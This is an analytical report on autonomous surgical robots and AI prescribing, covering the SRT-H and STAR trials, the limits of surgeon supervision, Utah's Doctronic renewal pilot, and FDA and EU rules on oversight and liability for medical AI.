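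In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved less and had smoother motions but was nearly 41 percent slower. The researchers altered the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without actually clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs. The extra time hardly matters if the result is as good, since these steps are a small part of the operation.

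### Why the robot has to correct itself

A robot has many chances to fail during a long procedure. If it succeeded at each of 17 steps 97 percent of the time and could not recover from a failure, it would finish only 0.97^17, or about 60 percent, of its operations. To finish 95 percent, it would need to succeed at each step 99.7 percent of the time. The task is much easier if the robot can recover, because a missed grasp then delays the operation by a few seconds instead of making it fail.

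The high-level network chose the right task 97 percent of the time, and its correction flag was right 95 percent of the time. With a new choice every three seconds, a 3 percent error rate means one wrong task about every 100 seconds. Some of these errors were probably harmless disagreements over when one step ended and the next began. The network picked the right correction from 18 possible movements only 70 percent of the time. A wrong correction is often tolerable if the network can issue a better one three seconds later, before an instrument has closed on the tissue, but it is much more dangerous when the next movement is a cut.

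The researchers tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time, a method called ablation. They removed the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras, the two-level structure, and an extra round of training that refined the high-level network's instructions while the robot was running. They compared the versions on success, time and ability to recover, and concluded that the two-level structure made the robot better at recovering from mistakes. This is plausible, since a single network would have to learn both the order of the steps and how to correct mistakes from the same stream of movements, but the conclusion is based on one task on one kind of organ.

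Jacobs had SRT-H in mind when he wrote that robotic surgery had reached Level 4. Yang and colleagues reserve that level for robots that make medical decisions, but SRT-H decided only which of 17 known steps came next and how to carry it out. It also started work only after the riskiest stage, the dissection that leads to the critical view of safety.

### What eight successes establish

Eight successes out of eight is a perfect score, but it is compatible with a fairly unreliable robot. If the true success rate were 63 percent, the robot would still succeed eight times in a row about once in 40 attempts (0.63^8 is about 0.025). Statisticians therefore put the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval at 63 percent. Longer runs of success narrow the range:

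| Consecutive successes | Lower end of the 95% interval | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 37% |
| 30 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The calculation does not mean that the robot probably fails a third of the time. It means that eight operations cannot rule this out.

Surgeons do far better than 63 percent, so a useful trial must be able to detect rare injuries. Suppose a trial aims to show that a robot seriously injures fewer than 3 in every 1,000 patients, the rate used earlier for bile duct injuries. If the true rate were exactly 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no serious injury in *n* operations would be 0.997^n, which falls to 5 percent at about 1,000 operations. The trial would therefore need about 1,000 consecutive cases without a serious injury, or about 1,230 under the stricter standard used for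 the table, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error. A single serious injury would raise the requirement from 1,000 cases to about 1,580.

The cases must be consecutive because a team that left out the difficult gallbladders would learn only about easy ones. If the developers retrain the networks after 600 operations, the new version may handle some situations worse than the old one, and it is hard to say how many of the 600 should still count. A hospital that used the robot 200 times a year would need five years to reach 1,000 operations with a single version. To finish sooner, several hospitals would have to pool their cases, and the developers would still have to hold off on improving the robot until the count was complete.

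### What dead tissue leaves out

These calculations apply only to organs like the ones in the test. A gallbladder on a bench doesn't bleed when the robot nicks an artery or move with the patient's breathing. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* lists bleeding, breathing and a blocked view among the things that might make SRT-H fail. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, adds that the gut moves by itself, different organs can look alike, and anatomy varies between patients.

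The researchers tested SRT-H with red dye to imitate blood, and it still performed well although it had never trained on that appearance, which shows some tolerance of a change in colour. But real bleeding continues and can cover the cut vessel within seconds, and the surgeon may have to press on the area, call for suction, warn the anaesthetist and open the abdomen. Recordings of removed organs contain no examples of any of this for a network to copy.

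STAR's results give a rough idea of how much harder it is to operate in a living body. The robot needed twice as many corrections per stitch in live pigs as on artificial bowel, even though the artificial bowel moved and the researchers deliberately disturbed it. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the difference to several small problems, including swollen bowel that didn't fit the tool's jaws, escaping gas, and instruments that bent against the opening in the skin. A bench test would be unlikely to include all of these. SRT-H might have less trouble because it learned to recover from errors, or more because it uses ordinary camera images without markers. Finding out would require a trial in live animals.

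Autonomous surgery will be harder in some parts of the body than in the abdomen. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, predicts that breathing and nearby major blood vessels will delay the use of autonomous robots in chest surgery.

### Newer trials and who moved the instruments

Several demonstrations in 2026 involved robots with some independence, but in most of them a surgeon still did the operating. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports live trials in which software controlled the camera through entire soft-tissue operations. The software recognised the stage of the operation and what the surgeon was doing, then chose the view. Surgeons had a better view and reported a lower workload than with a human camera assistant.

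*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested whether a robot could learn to follow the thread while a surgeon sews, a task usually done by an assistant. The suturing robot STAR needed a person to clear loose thread after each stitch, so handling thread is one of the tasks a robot would need to do to sew alone.

| | Tested on | Who or what did the surgical work | What the software chose |
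|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2016 | Removed pig tissue and live pigs | Robot, with a person adjusting about two stitches in five | Where to put the stitches |
| STAR, 2022 | Artificial bowel and live pigs | Robot, with a person adjusting one stitch in three in the pigs | Two possible plans, from which a person picked |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Removed pig gallbladders | Robot | The next step, the corrections and the movements |
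| Automatic camera, 2026 | Live operations | Surgeon | The view |
| Humanoid, July 2026 | Live pigs | Surgeon, by remote control | Nothing about the surgery |

The humanoid's operations came closest to a complete gallbladder removal in a living body, but human operators controlled the robot remotely. SRT-H had the most autonomy, though its test was the least lifelike. No robot in the table combined SRT-H's level of autonomy with a test as lifelike as the humanoid's.

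Camera control is a sensible first task to automate. A bad view is annoying and occasionally dangerous, but the surgeon notices it at once and can stop. The same is true of a dropped thread. Using robots as assistants also gives developers experience of real operations, including bleeding and poor light, before anyone lets a robot cut.

*Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) describes a programme at ARPA-H, an American government agency for ambitious health research, that aims to speed up the development of autonomous surgical robots, not just assistants. Participants at the workshop concluded that autonomy in medicine would come in increments and keep people at its centre.

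### How far a tool travels before anyone can react

Nearly all of these projects rely on a surgeon to watch and step in when needed. Whether that protects the patient depends on how far the tool moves before the surgeon reacts. A tool moving at 10 mm a second travels 2 mm in 0.2 seconds, about the time most people need to press a button when they are expecting a signal. The surgeon first has to see that a movement is wrong, which may well take a second.

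| Tool speed | Travel in 0.2 seconds | Travel in 0.5 seconds | Travel in 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm a second | 0.2 mm | 0.5 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 mm a second | 1 mm | 2.5 mm | 5 mm |
| 10 mm a second | 2 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm |

The robot's stopping distance adds to this. Near the main bile duct or a large artery, a few millimetres can separate a near miss from an injury, so a stop button is a poor defence against a sudden wrong movement, though it works better against a slow drift or a bad plan.

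One remedy is to move the tool more slowly. If the supervisor takes one second to react, the tool can move no faster than 1 mm a second to stop within 1 mm of where the supervisor wanted. At that speed, it needs 50 seconds to cross 5 cm. A robot can move faster in open space and slow down near tissue, but this still adds considerable time. In live pigs, STAR took 36 minutes longer than the surgeon did. Planning and supervision account for about half of that difference, and cautious speed limits for much of the rest.

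A robot can enforce a protected zone within milliseconds, as Mako does, but in soft tissue the zone has to move with the organ. In live pigs, STAR's network was right about 90 percent of the time when judging whether the bowel was moving, so a boundary that relied on the bowel being still would sometimes be in the wrong place.

A robot could also stop automatically when it pushes too hard, but STAR could not do this reliably because its force sensor was on the arm, outside the body. The sensor measured the force on the bowel combined with the force of the instrument against the opening in the skin. With at least seven unknown quantities and only six measurements, the force at the instrument's tip could not be calculated. Saeidi and colleagues plan to put a sensor near the tip.

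When a supervisor must approve an irreversible action before it starts, they don't have to react in time to stop it. STAR's needle takes half a second to pass through the bowel, which stays still for just over a second at the end of each breath. A supervisor who noticed a problem after the needle had started would probably be too late. In the operations on live pigs, the operator could look at the tissue in the jaws for as long as necessary before approving the stitch.

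The team would eventually like to replace this check with a sensor that detects whether both layers of bowel are in the jaws. The sensor would be an interlock. It would probably detect the layers more reliably than a tired person looking at a flat image, but it would not detect that the bowel had turned a bad colour.

SRT-H allows a different kind of control, in which a person can override its instructions by speaking. A spoken correction is suitable when the robot is heading for the wrong tube, but it takes a second or two to say, so it can't replace an automatic stop.

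### When immediate human control is the hazard

Some engineers argue that letting a person intervene at any moment may make the patient less safe. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for people who work on device regulation, gives the example of a learning robot for eye surgery. The surgeon may be unable to sense what the robot senses or decide quickly enough, and may take over without knowing the robot's state. The chapter suggests that such a robot might have to work without real-time human control. People would oversee it continuously and review its results afterward, both for individual patients and for groups of patients.

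*Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, describes laser eye surgery as a programmed sequence in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea. Few people think a surgeon could do this better by hand. The review puts these lasers at Level 4, along with bone-milling robots. That seems too high on Yang and colleagues' scale, because the lasers follow the surgeon's settings and make no medical decisions.

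The other examples in *Surgery 4.0* are bone milling and radiation aimed at targets inside the skull. In all of them, either a device or bone can hold the target still, and the surgeon can plan nearly everything in advance. The argument for removing immediate control is strong under those conditions. It is much weaker for surgery on the bowel or an inflamed gallbladder, where the surgeon may discover halfway through that the plan was wrong. Even though bone is among the most predictable tissues in the body, ROBODOC's patients suffered muscle damage that the plan did not cover.

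Reviewing an operation afterward also protects only later patients, not the one who had the operation, and the chapter does not discuss this limit.

In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), researchers and surgeons at King's College London take the opposing view. They expect surgeons to keep leading each procedure, supervising it and making the high-level decisions, while nurses supervise the assisting robots. Russell Taylor, who led the team that built ROBODOC, responded that surgeon and robot need the same understanding of the situation, and that a model of the individual patient should keep the robot inside protective boundaries. The surgeons Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi worried about how future surgeons would develop the judgment to oversee such machines.

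A surgeon can be formally in charge of a robot without having the means to control it. In *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out that surgeons keep full responsibility for the result, but engineers have put far more effort into autonomy than into ways for surgeons to check it.

Navab and Jiang (2026), in *Dyadic Partnership (DP)*, propose that the robot and the surgeon discuss what to do. The robot would show its estimate of what lies beneath the surface, offer alternative plans with their likely outcomes, and mark what is uncertain. As they point out, most existing shared-control systems divide the work in a fixed way and have no good method for passing control back and forth or for adapting to how confident the surgeon is.

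But the proposal has not been tested in a trial, and a conversation takes time. Navab and Jiang concede that a robot must sometimes act fast and inform its partner afterward. They also cite an evaluation of programs that generate video of what might happen next in an operation. The videos looked strikingly realistic, but the programs did not accurately model how surgical actions lead to their consequences. A surgeon might trust such a forecast because it looked real.

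Sorting the decisions by how long they take resolves much of this dispute. Nobody can supervise a needle movement that lasts half a second, so speed limits, boundaries and automatic stops have to control it. A surgeon needs several seconds or minutes to decide whether a tube is the duct or whether bleeding is bad enough to open the abdomen, and uses information the robot does not have. A robot that made the movements itself but waited for a surgeon before every cut would satisfy most people on both sides. SRT-H already pauses while someone loads clips and changes tools, so another pause with the blades around the tube would add little time to the operation.

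Such approvals are most useful while the robot performs poorly, as is also true when doctors review an AI's diagnoses. STAR's operator had to adjust a third of the stitches in live pigs and so had good reason to look carefully. With a much better robot, a surgeon would probably start to approve cuts out of habit. Deliberate false alarms in a simulator might prevent this, but nobody seems to have tested the idea with surgeons and an autonomous robot.

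## Rules and liability when AI decides without a clinician

In a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Physicians had to approve every renewal in the first phase, which was still under way in July, but the plan is for the software eventually to send most renewals to a pharmacy before any clinician has seen them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* was therefore premature in describing the programme as working "without physician involvement".

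### How Utah's pilot works

Utah's AI office can suspend enforcement of particular state rules for one company at a time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works as follows:

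1. The patient proves their identity online and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The software matches the name on the label to the patient and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records.
3. It asks about the dose, the reason for the medicine, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health.
4. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.
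5. If the records conflict, the case is complicated or the answers suggest a problem with the drug, it passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

The original list had 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It left out controlled substances and injections. The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

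Physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | What physicians review | Original length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Every renewal, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards | The rest of the pilot |

The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to phase 2, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed butalbital, which is a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

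If the groups are the nine classes on the original list, physicians will check 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Checking the first 250 patients would have covered fewer than 30 prescriptions per class on average. Even 250 renewals without a serious injury would be compatible with a true injury rate of about 1.2 percent, so the new threshold is still low for blood thinners, though it is more than enough for vitamins.

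Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician, Becker's reported. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month at $4 per renewal would have paid only $24 in six months, so the $200 cap would have applied. A court might have refused to enforce those terms, but they could have discouraged injured patients from making a claim. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

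### The first results

The state published results after five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, because the physician wanted more information, such as a blood test |
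| AI passed the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, because the physician thought the AI was too cautious |

The 65 cases matter most because those renewals would go out unchecked in later phases. In phase 2, a physician would find them only after the pharmacy had received them. In phase 3, a sample of 5 to 10 percent would probably include three to seven of them.

Most of those cases may be harmless. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status report. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience and the system's range of languages.

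Slides from the State of Utah add that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors. But the reviewers judged each case from information the AI had collected, so two reviewers could agree and both miss something the AI never asked about.

### Objections from doctors and the state's replies

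In April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients without such checks could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the pilot as it ran in April, but it did not address the board's worry about what would happen once physicians stopped approving renewals in advance.

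Two critics gave examples of what software might miss. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash at a renewal, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. An article in Drug Topics (2026) noted that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic cannot.

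The state's better reply was that ordinary renewals are often careless too. Its May memorandum describes doctors covering for colleagues who work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on pharmacy records alone. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and missing doses can be dangerous. For adults without one, the fair comparison may be between an AI renewal and no renewal at all. Still, the state concedes in the memorandum that a full medical record helps most with long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

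Officials considered making access to those records compulsory, but instead recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share them or take a free video appointment, and ask those who decline both for a reason. They argued partly that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. This is hard to accept, because the list includes metformin, statins and thyroid hormone, and their memorandum includes kidney, liver and thyroid tests among its examples of useful information in a record. The memorandum's proposed safeguards for particular drugs are more convincing. For example, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician at about 90 days.

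Doctronic's published evidence doesn't come close to supporting co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim to Politico that its AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81 percent. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs, and agreement with doctors can't show that the AI is safer than they are.

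### Utah's newer pilots

Utah went further in October 2026, approving three more health pilots, including one in which software from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10 percent each month. The state seems to have taken the medical board's complaint about consultation seriously, since Nolla met the board before approval and a physician it chose will oversee the reviews.

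Nolla must also reach at least 95 percent agreement with physicians and catch every case in which a patient should not get the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91 percent would have fallen short, although the two companies' measures may differ. Software that tends to miss some patients who should be refused could still meet the second requirement by chance. If only five of the first 100 patients should be refused, software that misses a fifth of such patients would have about a one in three chance of catching all five (0.8^5 is about 0.33).

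Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. By late November, the Utah Department of Commerce had not announced in its list of AI news whether the agreement had been extended or had ended.

### When software counts as a medical device

A state can waive only its own rules, although Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says that Utah waived both state and federal rules against AI prescribing. Holland & Knight note that federal prescription law and the FDA's authority over medical devices still apply.

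A 2016 federal law exempts some software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a sensor or laboratory test.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

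The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a device because the clinician has no time to review its reasoning.

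Applied to tools from earlier sections, the conditions give results like these:

| Tool | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Software that marks mammograms | No, it analyses images |
| An alarm for sepsis | No, the decision is urgent |
| AI Consult, if a company sold it to American clinicians | Possibly, if clinicians can check the reason for each comment |
| Doctronic, once physicians no longer approve renewals | Probably not, because it acts for the patient and no professional reviews its recommendation first |

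Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told Politico in January that the programme was outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. This leaves the legal question open, and a later administration could answer it differently.

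### Whether clinicians will review the advice

The fourth condition is that a clinician can review the advice, but patients are protected only if the clinician does. Suppose a physician has an hour to approve 100 renewals. That leaves 36 seconds for each, enough to read a summary but probably not to compare it with the patient's last blood test. The software could display its reasons fully and qualify for the exemption even if the physician's review were a formality.

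The FDA's 2022 guidance cited automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions. But time pressure is only part of the problem, since radiologists with plenty of time also accepted wrong ratings in the experiments on automation bias. The 2026 change may make the bias slightly worse, because a clinician can accept a single recommendation without comparing options, as a list would require.

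The exemption is still defensible, because without something like it the FDA might have to approve every electronic guideline and drug-interaction checker, and slow approval could keep useful tools from patients. But the FDA does not request evidence about how people use exempt software. A tool can therefore go untested because clinicians are able to check its advice, even though finding out whether they do check it would require testing.

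### Testing with users and changing the model

In its main guidance on human factors for devices, from 2016, the FDA asks makers to identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. It also asks them to include at least 15 people from each distinct user group in the final test. In a January 2025 draft on AI devices, the FDA also asked makers to explain how people would use the model's output and, for some devices, to measure how well the person and the AI perform together.

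Automation bias is common enough to show up even in a test with 15 people. If clinicians catch 60 percent of a model's errors, and the maker gives each of 15 clinicians one case with wrong advice, the chance that all 15 catch it is 0.6^15, or about 1 in 2,100. A test of the usual size would therefore almost certainly expose the problem, if the maker counts "notice that the AI is wrong" as a critical task. Clinicians would probably catch more errors in the test than in practice, because people in a test expect something to go wrong, so a tool that did badly even in the test would need redesigning.

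Models also change after approval, and significant changes normally need a new FDA review. Since a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining an eye-screening model to accept pictures from another camera.
2. The method for making and testing the change, including the data, the minimum accuracy and what the maker will do if the new version fails.
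3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without seeking approval again. This is sensible for a new camera, and it gives makers a reason to fix known weaknesses quickly. It works less well if a better model changes its users' behaviour. Nurses may trust a sepsis model more if it gives fewer false alarms, and may then watch unflagged patients less closely. A test on stored records would show the drop in false alarms but not the change in how nurses watch patients.

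Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised a similar concern about Utah in a commentary quoted by TechTarget. She warned of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than at the start. Utah's agreement lets Doctronic use clinical outcomes to improve its AI, but the phases are based on numbers of patients or prescriptions, not software versions. Phase 3 could therefore use a version that physicians never reviewed in advance. Sending a drug group back to phase 1 after a major update would prevent that.

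### Article 14 and the Omnibus in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules for the people who supervise AI. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device, as it does for most medical AI. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, to a degree that suits its risks and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Another article requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with suitable training, competence and authority.

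Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual in a law, and requires the maker to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since wrong AI advice has misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. A maker could probably satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear manual, a stop button and a training course, without measuring how many errors the overseers catch. Technical standards could require that measurement.

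The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, came into force in July 2026 and postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The second applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which originally had until August 2027.

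The delay may also exempt more products from the duties. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on sale only if its maker significantly changes the design after the deadline. A hospital could therefore buy a model in 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying, though EU device law still would.

In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed a bigger change. It would amend device law so that the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, and would let the Commission add AI requirements to device law later. Manufacturers complain, with some reason, that two overlapping laws mean two sets of paperwork. But current device law has no close equivalent of the AI Act's Article 14, which requires human oversight, so the change would weaken that requirement unless the Commission replaced it.

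### One injury, two versions

Safety rules apply before anyone is hurt, and liability decides who pays afterwards. Suppose a surgeon in the United States is removing an inflamed gallbladder, using software that colours tissue green where it is safe to cut and red where it is dangerous. In the first case, the software wrongly colours the main bile duct green, and the surgeon cuts it. In the second, the software correctly colours the duct red, but the surgeon thinks the colour is wrong and cuts the duct anyway, causing the same injury.

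| | Surgeon followed wrong guidance | Surgeon rejected correct guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Liable if a careful surgeon would have confirmed the anatomy first | Liable if a careful surgeon would have stopped, and the recorded warning helps the patient prove it |
| Hospital | Usually liable for an employed surgeon's negligence, and for its own if it skipped training or an update | The same, and more exposed if it knew that staff ignored warnings |
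| Maker | Liable if the patient proves that a defect or a poor warning caused the injury | Seldom liable, unless frequent false alarms or a confusing display led to the rejection |

Whether the surgeon is liable depends on negligence, which means failing to do what a reasonably careful surgeon would have done. A green marking is a poor excuse for skipping the critical view of safety, the usual check before cutting. If the surgeon did the check properly and the anatomy was still misleading, the patient may lose against the surgeon in both versions, because neither an injury nor disagreement with a computer proves negligence.

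In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the lawyers Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that this rule encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned. Doctors are fairly safe legally if they give standard care, whatever the AI recommends, but they take a legal risk if they follow unusual advice from it, even if the AI is usually right.

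The standard of care will probably shift as more surgeons use such software, and juries may already be taking AI findings into account before the courts do. In an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality that AI had found than against one who missed it without AI. If surgeons expect the same treatment, they will reject fewer warnings, even when the warnings are wrong. A lawyer can show the jury a recording of a rejected warning, but juries don't see the cases in which a surgeon was right to reject one, because nobody was injured and nobody sued.

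The maker is harder to sue because the patient has to show both that the software was defective and that the surgeon would not have cut the duct without the green marking. Proving a defect may require the software's training data, its version history and expensive experts. In many US states, a maker can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Federal law also blocks many claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review, but usually not over devices that reached the market because they resembled an older one, as most AI devices do. The TruDi lawsuits, which concern the first version of the case, may show how courts handle these questions.

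A revised EU directive on product liability may make it easier for patients to sue the makers of medical AI. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume one when the patient shows that it is likely. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims against surgeons and hospitals still depend mostly on national law.

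### Blame without control

A patient's lawyer will often pursue the surgeon first, because surgeons are easy to identify, carry insurance and performed the operation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued more generally that human operators can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. She compared these operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

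Elish's main cases were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, confusing displays and poor handovers left the operators struggling to understand what was happening, but public accounts focused on their mistakes. Her argument rests on a few well-studied accidents, so it shows that operators can be blamed this way but not how often they are. It also fits some medical jobs better than others. It applies less well to a surgeon who can see the bile duct and chooses when to cut, because that surgeon has far more control than a pilot whose instruments disagree.

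The argument fits Utah's named physicians much better. Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name so that there is, in the AI office's words, "an accountable practitioner behind every order". In phase 3, a physician whose name is on 1,000 renewals might have looked at 50 to 100 of them. The name gives the pharmacist someone to call, but it doesn't give the physician control over the renewal. The agreement protects these physicians from state discipline if they only lend their name and never deal with the patient. Patients can still sue, however, so a physician could face a malpractice claim over a renewal they never saw.

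IDx-DR's maker accepted liability for the system's diagnoses. That seems fair, because no clinician is in a position to correct the diagnoses, and the company trained the model, chose the threshold and set the quality check. The clinic remains responsible for its own part, such as referring patients who test positive. This arrangement is easier for a narrow product whose error rates the company has measured than for software that answers any medical question.

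### Who should carry responsibility

The simplest position is that a clinician should always be responsible. Patients then know whom to turn to, and the clinician has a reason to check the AI's work. This works when the clinician can realistically find the AI's errors, as when a surgeon reviews a plan before the first cut. It is unfair when the clinician reviews only one case in twenty, and it gives the manufacturer less reason to improve the product.

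In its 2019 policy on autonomous AI, the American Medical Association said that developers are best placed to manage the risk of system failure or misdiagnosis, and must accept liability for it and insure themselves. A developer can correct a fault for every patient at once, which no single doctor can do. But a developer that is liable for missed disease and not for needless referrals will tend to build a system that refers too many people, so a regulator would still need to monitor false alarms.

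Hospitals arguably share responsibility because they choose the software, set its threshold and decide how many alerts each nurse must handle. A small clinic can do much less. It may have no one who can test a model, and a rule that suits a university hospital could discourage the clinic from using helpful software.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI to earn something like a medical licence. He told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect already given one to "something that is not human", and argues that such systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Regulators could suspend a licence after a serious error. But software has no livelihood to lose and can't pay damages, so a company would still have to take responsibility for it.

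A country could also compensate patients without asking who was at fault, as New Zealand does for many treatment injuries. This would help most in cases like the gallbladder operation, where the surgeon, the hospital and the maker can each blame the others. It does little to prevent further injuries unless makers and hospitals pay more into the compensation fund when their systems hurt more people.

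These positions conflict less if responsibility for an error falls on whoever could have prevented it. The maker would answer for a wrong marking that a careful surgeon could not have caught, the surgeon for cutting without the usual check, and the hospital for running an outdated version. Courts already try to assign responsibility in roughly this way, but they are slow and have poor records to work from. By the same principle, Doctronic would be responsible for renewals that no physician has reviewed, and Utah could write that into any extension instead of relying on the name on the prescription.
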